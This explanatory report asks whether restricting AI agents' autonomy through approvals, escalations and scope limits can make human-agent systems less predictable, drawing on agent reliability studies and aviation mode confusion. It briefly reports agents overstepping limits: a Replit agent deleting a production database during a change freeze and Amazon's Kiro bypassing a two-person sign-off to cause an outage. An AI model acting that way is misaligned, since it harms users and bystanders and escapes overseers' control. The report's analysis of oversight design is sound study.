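# Can restricting an AI agent's autonomy make its behavior less predictable?

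## What it means to restrict an agent's autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools to do things like run programs, edit files, send messages and buy things. People who use agents usually limit what the agents may do alone, expecting the limits to make harm rarer and behavior more predictable. But limits may not always make behavior more predictable. An agent that keeps stopping for a person's decision forms a combined system with that person, and this system could be more erratic than the agent working alone. The question is whether and under which limits this happens.

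Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to replace an outdated library in a large program. The job takes perhaps forty actions, including searches, edits, package installations and test runs. In one setup, the agent stops before nearly every action and waits for approval. The programmer reads the command, approves it, and does something else until the next prompt. In the other setup, the programmer describes the job, leaves, and returns to a finished change with a summary. The model, the task and the computer are the same in both.

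Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can work with or without routine approval from a person. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user, so work continues without routine prompts. Manual approval used to be the default, but interactive sessions now usually start in auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described manual approval as safe but said it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) observes that practitioners often have only these two options, reviewing every step or receiving a report at the end.

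### Agents and autonomy

Researchers have no single definition of an agent. Wang and colleagues define one as a system that perceives its surroundings, reasons with some independence and acts toward a user's goals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more broadly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Both definitions require the ability to act, so an agent can run a destructive command that a chatbot could only write for the user to run.

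Autonomy is how much a system does without involving a person, and over what range of actions. It differs from capability, which is how well the system performs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, makes the same distinction. A developer can therefore restrict an agent's autonomy without changing its underlying model.

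The definition still covers several quantities that can change independently, including how long an agent works unattended. Anthropic timed Claude Code from the start of a turn until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Turn length is a rough measure of delegation, since a faster model does the same work in less time. It also differs from task difficulty, which the evaluation group METR measures by how long a person would need for the work. METR estimated that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete tasks of nearly five hours on that scale with a 50 percent success rate.

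Restricting an agent can also mean narrowing the range of actions it is permitted to take. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do little damage, even if it works unsupervised. Another agent may have a browser, a code editor and a company's files, but consult its user constantly. Feng and colleagues call the range of permitted actions "agency" and reserve "autonomy" for the degree of user involvement. A broader sense of autonomy that covers both suits this report's question better, because an organization can restrict an agent either by giving it fewer tools or by having it consult its user more often.

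A person may share a task with a machine and still be unable to overrule it immediately. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for automated cars, requires a driver-assistance feature to disengage immediately when the driver asks. It allows a highly automated car to delay, for example by handing over the driving gradually if the car is halfway through a tight curve.

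Under partial autonomy, a machine and a person each control, or make decisions for, part of one task. Under fuller autonomy, the machine does more of the task before a person gets involved again, though it may still work within firm limits and under checks. The overseer is the person responsible for watching, approving, correcting or stopping the system. A handoff happens when control, or a decision the task depends on, passes between machine and person in either direction. For example, a programmer who answers a permission prompt takes part in a handoff, even without writing any code, because the next step can't start until they answer.

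### Four kinds of restriction

A scope limit is a fixed boundary on what an agent can access or do, which software enforces without asking a person each time. Claude Code has several. A deny rule blocks a chosen tool or command in every mode, and a sandbox (a closed-off environment) limits what a running command can access or change. Another setting, meant for automated pipelines, refuses any action that would otherwise trigger a prompt, so the session never waits for input.

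An instruction to an agent is weaker than a scope limit. If a user tells the agent not to upload its changes, the classifier treats this as a reason to block the upload. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule.

Step approval requires a person to accept each action, or each action of a certain kind, before the agent takes it. Manual mode is the broad version. A narrower version leaves the agent in auto mode but requires it to ask before sending code to a shared repository.

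In an escalation, the agent starts the handoff by asking for help or a decision. Sometimes the model asks because a request is unclear. Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped. The most common reason, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, while requests for missing passwords or other access made up 12 percent. Escalation can also follow a fixed rule. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question.

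A person can also interrupt the agent while it is working. In the same data, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). No rule specifies when to interrupt, so interruption depends on somebody watching the agent, or at least checking on it at the right moment.

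Step approval, escalation and interruption create handoffs. A scope limit by itself does not, because an agent that runs into a deny rule has to find another route or give up, and nobody needs to work out at that moment what it was doing and why. The concern that combined systems behave erratically is about handoffs, so it applies to some restrictions more than others. A company could halve an agent's powers with scope limits without adding any handoffs, or add a hundred handoffs a day without changing its powers.

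One kind of restriction can lead to another. For example, a scope limit leads to an escalation if the blocked agent asks its user for help. Auto mode's classifier is an automated check, meaning software that allows or blocks an action in place of a person. There is no handoff while the classifier keeps doing this, but the rule about repeated blocks can bring the person back abruptly.

### Scales of autonomy

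Engineers have ranked ways of dividing control between people and computers for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and proposed a ten-level scale. It runs from a person doing the whole job to the computer doing it and deciding whether to tell anyone. At level 5, the computer carries out its chosen action if the person approves, and at level 6 it tells the person early enough for them to stop it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting company-built agents by risk, traces a line from this scale through the levels of driving automation to the recent scales for AI agents.

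The driving levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may stop supervising but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system also drives only under certain conditions, but it doesn't need a person to take over because it can bring the car to a safe stop itself. A Level 5 system can drive under any conditions.

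Feng and colleagues rank AI agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate all five roles with the same model, tools and request, which is for a study of generative AI's economic impact in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

| User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes pages while the user plans and leads | Direct the whole workflow |
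| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then works on its share alongside the user | Edit the plan and take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the research and asks for preferences and expertise | Pause the agent, comment and request changes |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Supply what is missing; accept or refuse |
| 5. Observer | Produces the full report, with analysis and figures, unaided | Read the activity log or use an emergency off-switch |

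SAE International acknowledges that its levels combine two things in a single number: how the work is divided between person and machine, and the conditions under which that division holds. An airport shuttle on an enclosed track can be Level 4, and such shuttles have run for decades, while a Level 3 car that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs much better technology. SAE therefore treats the levels as names for categories and warns against assuming that a higher number means a better system. Its standard also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because people use it for systems that depend on outside help.

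The levels also describe how people are meant to use a system, which may differ from what they do. Under the SAE scheme, a person who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the "fallback-ready user", the one who is supposed to take over on request, whether or not they are able to.

Autonomy levels don't specify how many handoffs of control occur or when, which is their most serious omission for this question. An "approver" might answer two prompts in a day or two hundred. Handoffs also don't decrease steadily as the level rises. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user and agent communicate most often at level 2, the collaborator. In driving automation, moving down from Level 4 to Level 3 adds a handoff on which safety may depend. Moving a system one level toward human control may therefore add handoffs.

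A system doesn't always stay at one level of autonomy. A car can offer a Level 2 feature on the highway and a Level 4 feature in a parking garage, and a Claude Code user can change the permission mode mid-session with a keystroke. Accident records seldom include these details. When Wang and colleagues coded 695 incidents involving AI agents, they classified autonomy as either low or high because the reports rarely described approval requirements or the range of permitted actions consistently enough for finer distinctions.

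### Why people restrict agents

One reason to restrict an agent's autonomy is that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes, as Feng and colleagues point out. If each of the programmer's forty actions independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 67 percent (0.99^40). Real agents often notice and repair their own mistakes, so this figure is only an illustration. Still, a person who catches an error at step five keeps the agent from building the remaining thirty-five steps on it.

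Some actions cannot be undone. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a company founder's production database, the live data that the business ran on, during a freeze on changes. The founder learned of it afterward, but an enforced approval prompt would have offered a chance to refuse. Wang and colleagues recount another case from 2025, in which Amazon's Kiro agent was using an engineer's elevated access to fix a bug. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, affecting people who had never dealt with the agent. Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon, though one deletion can matter more than a great many harmless edits. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions made up 0.8 percent of nearly a million tool calls (individual uses of a tool by an agent) that it sampled from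 its business customers and other developers.

People also restrict agents so that someone is responsible for the result. A physician or lawyer who uses an agent remains responsible for the work, but responsibility is hard to assign when the agent acted unsupervised. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that requires a lot of expertise, where the lack of a human decision could have legal consequences. Requiring approval for each step gives an organization a record of who approved which action.

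## What predictability means and how handoffs could reduce it

Predictability is how well a particular observer can predict what a system will do. To call an agent predictable, one has to specify the observer, the system and what the observer is predicting, such as the agent's next command or whether the finished work will be correct.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines a system's unpredictability as the average error of the best forecaster in a group with the same limits on data and computing power. In symbols, Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], where p̂ is the forecast, v is the outcome and S scores the error. Forecasters with better tools may find a pattern that others miss, so the same machine can be predictable to one group and not to another. Even the best forecaster will make some error if the outcome depends on chance. If a biased coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the best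 forecast is 70 percent at every toss, and its average squared error is still 0.21.

The paper illustrates this with six self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5 percent, so a buyer who compared only the averages would think them equally good. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can tell in advance whether to use it. Another performs worse in fog. Two depend on both conditions, and the last two show no pattern that a simple forecasting rule can capture.

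Different observers want to predict different things. When a coding agent is replacing an outdated library, the programmer, as a user, wants to know whether the finished change will work. As an overseer, the same programmer needs to anticipate the agent's next command well enough to judge it. A colleague who shares the code is a bystander who never saw the request and notices only that files have changed. A safety engineer at the company that makes the agent might accurately forecast how many of a million sessions will end in a deleted file, without being able to identify any of them.

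The system being predicted can be the agent alone or the agent together with a person, and adding the person could raise or lower predictability. If an agent proposes the same command every day, and a programmer approves it on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, the agent is predictable but the pair is not. A careful editor who turns an agent's uneven drafts into uniformly sound ones makes the pair more predictable than the agent alone.

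Observers can also misjudge how well they predict a system. In *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), 200 people tried to predict how a program would classify the sentiment of texts. Their predictions got worse when the program was more random, but they felt it was just as predictable. Explaining the program's answers changed how predictable it felt, but not how well people predicted it. Similarly, a user who has read dozens of approval prompts might feel confident about the agent's next move but be no better at predicting it.

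### Reliability, control and safety

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition is hard to apply to AI agents because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, and nobody can list in advance the requests and conditions an agent will meet. They use "reliability" to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The classical definition is more useful here because it treats reliability and predictability as separate properties.

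A coding agent that always broke the program by deleting the same configuration file would be unreliable but predictable, because its user would know what was going to happen and could restore the file afterward. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary of terms for autonomous systems, separates reliability from predictability for this reason. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also accepts that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so it recommends balancing predictability against performance.

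Control is the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions or correct it. A thrown stone follows a predictable path that nobody can change, while a machine with a working off-switch can be controlled even if it moves at random. Step approval gives a person more control almost by definition, but it may not help anyone predict what the system will do. Control and predictability are still connected, because an overseer who can't anticipate trouble won't know when to stop the system.

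Safety concerns how often harm occurs and how bad it is. A driverless car that halts whenever its software is unsure may never hit anyone, but its passengers can't tell when they will arrive, and the driver behind can't tell when to brake. The car is safe but unpredictable, though its stops could eventually cause a rear-end collision. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety from how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

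### How to measure predictability

One way to measure predictability is to run the same task several times and see how much the results vary. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest released in May 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service requests from the τ-bench benchmark. A model's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and an even split would score 0.

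Consistency was modest for all the models, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but performed them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to reach a solution.

An agent can also score high on consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, the least accurate agent succeeded on 16.7 percent of tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency. Another agent succeeded on 66.5 percent and scored 0.69. Few people would choose the first agent, even though it may be easier to plan around.

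When results are graded on a scale, researchers can measure the gap between good and bad runs. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) ran each instruction ten times per model and setting. They call the 90th-percentile score "aptitude" and the gap between the 90th- and 10th-percentile scores "unreliability". Ten runs that all score 60 have the same average as five runs at 90 and five at 30, but unreliability is 0 in the first case and 60 in the second. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) adopts these measures because an average can hide whether a system has become consistently worse or merely less predictable.

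An overseer usually has to decide what to do about one particular run, which requires a forecast. The Brier score is a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An 80 percent forecast of success scores 0.04 if the run succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Good forecasts need calibration, meaning that runs rated at 80 percent succeed about 80 percent of the time. They also need discrimination, meaning that runs that succeed get higher ratings than runs that fail. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which runs to check.

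Rabanser and colleagues define an agent's predictability as 1 minus its Brier score, using the confidence the agent reports after finishing each task. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

This measure uses only the agent's own forecasts, and an outsider might predict better. The agent with 16.7 percent accuracy scored 0.43 for predictability because it was badly overconfident. Someone who knew only its success rate, and forecast a 16.7 percent chance of success every time, would have scored about 0.86.

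The measure's timing also limits its use, since an overseer would like a warning before the work is done. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate the chance of success before, during and after 100 coding tasks. One model succeeded 22 percent of the time but, when reviewing finished work, estimated a 77 percent chance of success on average. Estimates made during the work usually fell as it progressed, but they fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Estimates made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterward, though the differences could be due to chance.

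Training may help an agent predict its own failures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to forecast the outcome of its whole attempt at a task. The model learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, and an agent needs that ability to call for help only when a run is going wrong.

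### The argument against frequent handoffs

The argument that partial autonomy can be more erratic than fuller autonomy has five premises.

1. Handoffs add states that people must track. An agent working alone is either running or finished. Under step approval it may be running, waiting for an answer, resuming after an approval or looking for another route after a refusal. The user may also have given some commands standing permission. Anyone who mistakes the current state is likely to mistake what comes next. Against this, a handoff can also reveal the state. An approval prompt shows the exact command that is about to run, which the user of an uninterrupted agent may never see in advance.

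2. People often take over or decide badly at handoffs. They may have been busy with something else, and they may see a single command without the steps that led to it. Even so, an imperfect reviewer can stop some errors that nobody else would. Rabanser and colleagues describe human review as a backstop that makes an inconsistent suggestion annoying rather than dangerous. They credit it with the wide adoption of coding assistants that are not very reliable.

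3. Real failures cluster at handoffs. If they do, the trouble is more than theoretical. But people often get called in when something is already going wrong, so failures could cluster there even if every handoff helped, much as more people die in hospitals than in hotels. Accident records also tend to leave out the accidents that a handoff prevented.

4. Interruption makes the agent's own behavior more variable. A language model works from the text it has received so far, so a refusal or a new instruction can change everything that follows. Laban and Hayashi found that the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled when a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece. However, those models lacked information that they needed until late in the conversation, and a user who merely approves a command isn't withholding anything. Repeating the earlier details also recovered part of the loss.

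5. Fuller autonomy does not add as much uncertainty as it removes. With fewer handoffs, the result depends less on whether a person happens to be paying attention. But long stretches of independent work may be erratic in their own way. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that models' errors become more inconsistent as their sequences of reasoning and actions get longer. An agent left alone for forty steps might therefore stray further than one that a person corrects every five.

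The argument depends most heavily on premise 5, because handoffs may confuse people, lead to bad decisions and disrupt the agent, yet still remove more uncertainty than they add. The net effect on predictability may also differ between observers. A programmer who approves every step could get better at predicting the next command, while a colleague waiting for the finished work finds it harder to predict when it will arrive or what it will contain.

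### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent needs 20 steps to finish a task. At each step it has an independent 1 percent chance of taking a bad action, and one bad action ruins the task. Without review, the agent completes all 20 steps with probability 0.99^20, or 81.8 percent, so 18.2 percent of tasks fail.

Now suppose a person reviews every step and catches a share c of the bad actions. The handoff also has a chance h of causing an error itself, perhaps because the reviewer refuses a necessary command or the agent loses track of its plan. The risk at each step is then roughly:

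0.01(1 − c) + h

Let h be 0.5 percent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two values for c from a test with dangerous commands: 13.6 percent for human reviewers and 89 percent for the automated classifier.

| Arrangement | Risk per step | Tasks that fail | Average squared error of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1.00% | 18.2% | 0.149 |
| Review with c = 13.6%, h = 0.5% | 1.36% | 24.0% | 0.182 |
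| Review with c = 89%, h = 0.5% | 0.61% | 11.5% | 0.102 |

At the human reviewers' catch rate, review causes more failures than it prevents. A person who caught as much as the classifier would reduce failures by more than a third. If the classifier did the reviewing itself and its blocks caused no errors, h would be 0 and only 2.2 percent of tasks would fail.

Review breaks even when the risk per step is the same with it as without it:

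0.01(1 − c) + h = 0.01, so h = 0.01c

Whether a reviewer helps on balance doesn't depend on the number of steps. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of bad actions does more good than harm only if handoffs cause errors less than once in about 735 steps. For a reviewer who catches 89 percent, the limit is about once in 112 steps.

If the agent's chance of a bad action is p instead of 1 percent, review breaks even when the handoff error rate h equals p times the catch rate c. The better the agent, then, the fewer handoff errors it takes to make review harmful. If p fell to 0.1 percent, a reviewer with the 13.6 percent catch rate could cause only one error in about 7,350 steps before review became harmful. On riskier steps, review can cause more errors and still help. Suppose only two steps are risky, each with a 10 percent chance of a bad action, and a person reviews only those two. With c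 at 13.6 percent and h at 0.5 percent, the same weak reviewer lowers the failure rate from 19.0 to 17.4 percent.

The calculation is only as accurate as its value for h, which is a guess. It also assumes that reviewers stay equally attentive throughout and that all failures are equally bad, though a deleted database is far worse than a needless refusal.

Predictability also differs from the failure rate. In this example, bad actions occur at random, so the best forecast for every task is the failure rate. If that rate is f, the forecast's average squared error is f(1 − f), shown in the last column of the table. The error grows with the failure rate up to 50 percent, then shrinks because frequent failure is easy to predict. A reviewer who refused every command would make every task fail, so the forecasting error would be zero.

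Review can reduce both failures and predictability. If an agent always fails at database tasks, which make up 20 percent of its work, and never fails at anything else, anyone who knows this can predict every result. If a reviewer then prevents half of these failures at random and causes no new errors, the failure rate drops to 10 percent, but each database task now has a 50 percent chance of failing. The best forecaster's average squared error rises from 0 to 0.05, though most users would gladly accept that in exchange for fewer failures.

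## Mode confusion: losing track of what the machine is doing

The argument against frequent handoffs assumes that they add states for people to track. Airline cockpits are a good place to test this. Since the 1980s, pilots have shared the flying with computers that can hold an altitude, follow a route or land the plane, and researchers have studied how pilots lose track of what those computers are doing.

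### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a state of a machine that changes how it responds to the same input or event. With caps lock on, for example, a letter key types a capital instead of a small letter. A user makes a mode error by giving a command that suits one mode while the machine is in another. Mode confusion is the false belief about the machine's mode that leads to the error.

An automation surprise happens when a machine behaves differently than its user expected. Mode confusion often causes surprises, but each can occur without the other. A pilot might be wrong about the mode for an hour of level cruise without the aircraft doing anything unexpected. Another pilot might know the mode but be surprised because they misunderstand what it does.

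Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that early research on mode errors dealt with simple devices like word processors, which did nothing until somebody pressed a key. Newer cockpit automation also makes indirect mode changes, which happen without a direct command. It may switch modes when the plane reaches a target altitude, or when the pilot has asked for a climb too steep to keep a safe speed. Pilots can then get into trouble by doing nothing, because the mode they chose may have ended.

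An indirect mode change contributed to the crash of an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. Sarter and Woods explain that one of three ways a pilot could put the plane into a mode called open descent was to select a lower altitude when the plane was within 200 feet of the previously selected one and already leveling off. The pilot apparently did this without realizing that the plane was so close to the earlier altitude. In open descent, the engines went to idle and the automation kept up the plane's speed by descending steeply, regardless of any altitude limits in its program. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

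### Two state machines

A state machine describes the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes the automation as one state machine and the user's mental model of it as another. Both receive the same events. If some sequence of events leaves the two in states that don't match, the design can surprise its user.

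Suppose a coding agent has three modes. In Plan it only proposes changes, in Ask it requests approval before each change, and in Automatic it makes changes without asking. Pressing a key cycles the agent from Plan to Ask to Automatic and back to Plan. When the programmer accepts a plan, the agent also switches straight to Automatic without announcing it, but the programmer assumes that it switches to Ask.

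| Event | Agent's actual mode | Mode the programmer believes it is in |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts | Plan | Plan |
| Programmer accepts the plan | Automatic | Ask |
| Programmer presses the key | Plan | Automatic |
| Programmer presses the key again | Ask | Plan |
| Programmer presses the key a third time | Automatic | Ask |

If the programmer accepts the plan and then tells the agent to remove some old test files, expecting to review the list first, the agent deletes them without waiting for review. Pressing the key again doesn't fix the mismatch, because each press moves both the agent's mode and the programmer's belief about it forward by one step. The mismatch lasts until something reveals the actual mode, such as a label on the screen or a missing file. The mismatch after the first key press does less harm. The agent sits in Plan while the programmer thinks it is working, which wastes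 time but deletes nothing.

This example has only nine combinations of actual and believed mode, so a person can check them by hand. For larger systems, engineers use model checking, in which software explores every state the system can reach.

Rushby applied the method to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had permission to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain entered 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture, a setting that makes the plane level off at the selected height. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically entered a leveling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate to about 4,000 feet per minute, which canceled the leveling-off mode. Because the capture was already disarmed, the autopilot was no longer set to level off at 5,000 feet. As the plane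 passed that height, the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm." The plane leveled off at about 5,500 feet.

Rushby's model of the autopilot has two variables: the current flight mode and whether the capture is armed. The mental model has one, which is whether the pilot expects the plane to stop at the selected altitude. The two agree when:

expected stop = (capture armed OR plane leveling off)

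A program called Murφ tried the possible orders of events and found a mismatch in 0.24 seconds. Three events produced the mismatch: arming the capture, getting close to the altitude and selecting a new climb rate.

Removing this surprise exposed others. Leveson and Palmer, who had analyzed the same incident by hand, suggested keeping the capture armed until the plane reached its altitude. Rushby tested a version of this repair in Murφ and found that telling the plane to hold its current altitude now disarmed the capture, contrary to the mental model. After fixing that, he found that pressing the capture button again while the plane was leveling off disarmed the capture but didn't stop the plane from leveling off. Making the autopilot ignore the button at that point removed the last mismatch.

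Rushby then tested the repaired design with a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture could flip at any time. He added a light that showed whether the capture was armed. As long as the pilot checked the light before every action, none of those actions led to a surprise.

A real pilot may not have time to check. The autopilot in the simulator changed modes a tenth of a second before the captain adjusted the climb rate, so nobody could have read a warning light in between. A light might have helped afterward, since the plane took perhaps another 15 seconds to reach 5,000 feet. But a small window in the cockpit already showed the change by going from "ALT" to blank, and the captain seems to have missed it. Displays can also leave out what pilots need. Rushby cites an analysis by Degani and Heymann of an autopilot then in service that gave pilots too little information to predict the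 effects of some of their own actions.

Model checking finds designs that could confuse people, but it can't estimate how often they will. Rushby didn't know how closely his model matched the real autopilot, and the model ignores limits on human attention. Still, the method offers a way to measure the burden that the first premise describes. Rushby suggests that a machine may be too complex for people to operate reliably if even the simplest mental model that can track its behavior needs many states.

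### What pilots miss

Sarter and Woods asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline what confused them about the plane's automation, and 135 replied. In an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience on the plane, about 55 percent had agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent that they didn't understand all its modes and features. The 737 pilots gave similar answers. They also reported 28 cases of mode changes they hadn't commanded. Most often, the automation had stopped holding the selected rate of climb or descent to keep the plane's speed within limits, which could change the vertical rate dramatically. Pilots who had experienced such problems may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of problems that occur than of their frequency.

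Sarter and Woods next tested 20 pilots one at a time on an hour-long simulator flight. Fourteen had airline experience on the 737-300 and six were finishing their training. Before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, will push the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it.

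Near the end of the flight, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides a plane down to the runway. This removed an indication from the display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice. Experience helped with simpler errors. Five of the six trainees entered a new target, such as an altitude, at least once without engaging a mode needed to reach it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

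*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines. Each flew a one-hour simulated flight while equipment recorded their eye movements, which can show whether pilots look at the mode display. At three points, the researchers put a false mode on the display to see whether the pilot would notice.

The results, published in 2007, showed that pilots monitored basic flight information much more than the mode indications. They often failed to verify modes they had selected themselves or to notice automatic mode changes. In other cases they looked at an indication but didn't work out what it meant for the plane. Mumaw and Billman cite the study in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* as evidence that looking at an indication doesn't guarantee awareness of it. They add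 that people can be aware of information they haven't looked at directly, so eye movements are an imperfect measure of mode confusion.

These studies show that skilled professionals lose track of modes, but they can't isolate the cause because they didn't compare the same flights with fewer modes, better displays or fuller automation.

### Two accidents

Mode confusion rarely ends in a crash. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that most breakdowns between crews and automation have no significant consequences, because pilots usually compensate for the machine's shortcomings. But they typically discover a problem when the plane does something unexpected, and by then they may have little time to respond.

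In January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. SA Technologies, a research company, describes a possible mode error, still unproven, in which the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees. Sarter and Woods explain that pilots of some computerized airliners entered both kinds of target through the same display, where the two looked almost identical. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a plane descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 880 feet per minute, so the mistake would have made the plane descend nearly four times as fast as intended.

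Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high as it approached San Francisco in July 2013. The pilot selected a mode that made the plane begin to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a hold mode, in which it no longer controlled the plane's speed, but the pilot expected the autothrottle to keep the plane from flying too slowly. The plane lost speed, struck a seawall short of the runway and broke apart, and three passengers died. US investigators blamed the crew's handling of the approach and poor monitoring of airspeed, but also cited the complexity of the automation and inadequate explanations of it in manuals and training.

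The Asiana accident is better evidence against partial autonomy than the Air Inter accident. When the Asiana pilot took over part of the flying, he unknowingly switched off a function he still expected the machine to perform. The suspected problem on the Air Inter flight was an ambiguous display, which a clearer design could have fixed without changing how the crew and the automation divided the work.

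### Partial autonomy, many modes or poor feedback

Airliners gained more capable automation, more modes and longer delays between a command and its visible effect at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these changes caused the confusion. Sarter and Woods write that earlier systems had few modes, which changed only when the operator changed them, and that users could usually catch a mistake quickly.

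Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist whose work Sarter and Woods draw on, argued in 1990 that the problem was poor feedback rather than too much automation. A human copilot who had to turn the controls further and further to keep the plane level would probably mention it, while an autopilot might make the same corrections silently until it reached its limit. Norman thought the automation of the time had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over routine control, but it couldn't handle every abnormal situation or keep people informed as a colleague would. He concluded that making it either less or more intelligent would be an improvement. This resembles the case against partial autonomy, but Norman was criticizing the machine's abilities rather than the number of handoffs.

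Woods and Sarter argue that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They blame poor coordination between people and machines rather than "human error" or "over-automation". Researchers haven't settled on an explanation. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, describes two fundamentally different approaches, one based on how an individual ought to think and the other on how people and machines make sense of a situation together.

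Highly automatic systems also have modes, which is a reason to doubt that partial autonomy causes mode confusion. In the 737 survey, Sarter and Woods received 38 reports of confusion about how the vertical navigation mode worked. This mode belongs to the plane's highest level of automation and can fly a whole programmed descent without further input. Pilots couldn't picture the path it had calculated, so they sometimes couldn't predict what it would do next.

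However, those pilots still had to supervise the descent and intervene if it went wrong. A passenger on a fully automatic plane couldn't make a mode error, because passengers don't give the plane commands. Fuller autonomy can prevent mode errors by removing the person who would make them, even if the machine has as many modes as before. An air traffic controller would still need to know whether the plane was about to level off, though.

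The most direct evidence for the first premise comes from pilots moving between levels of automation. Sarter and Woods found that pilots often had difficulty when they moved gradually between levels, because they lost track of which modes and targets were active. Pilots also tended to make these changes during climbs and descents, when they were already busy. Discussions of cockpit automation often focus instead on the switch from automatic to manual flight, as when the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

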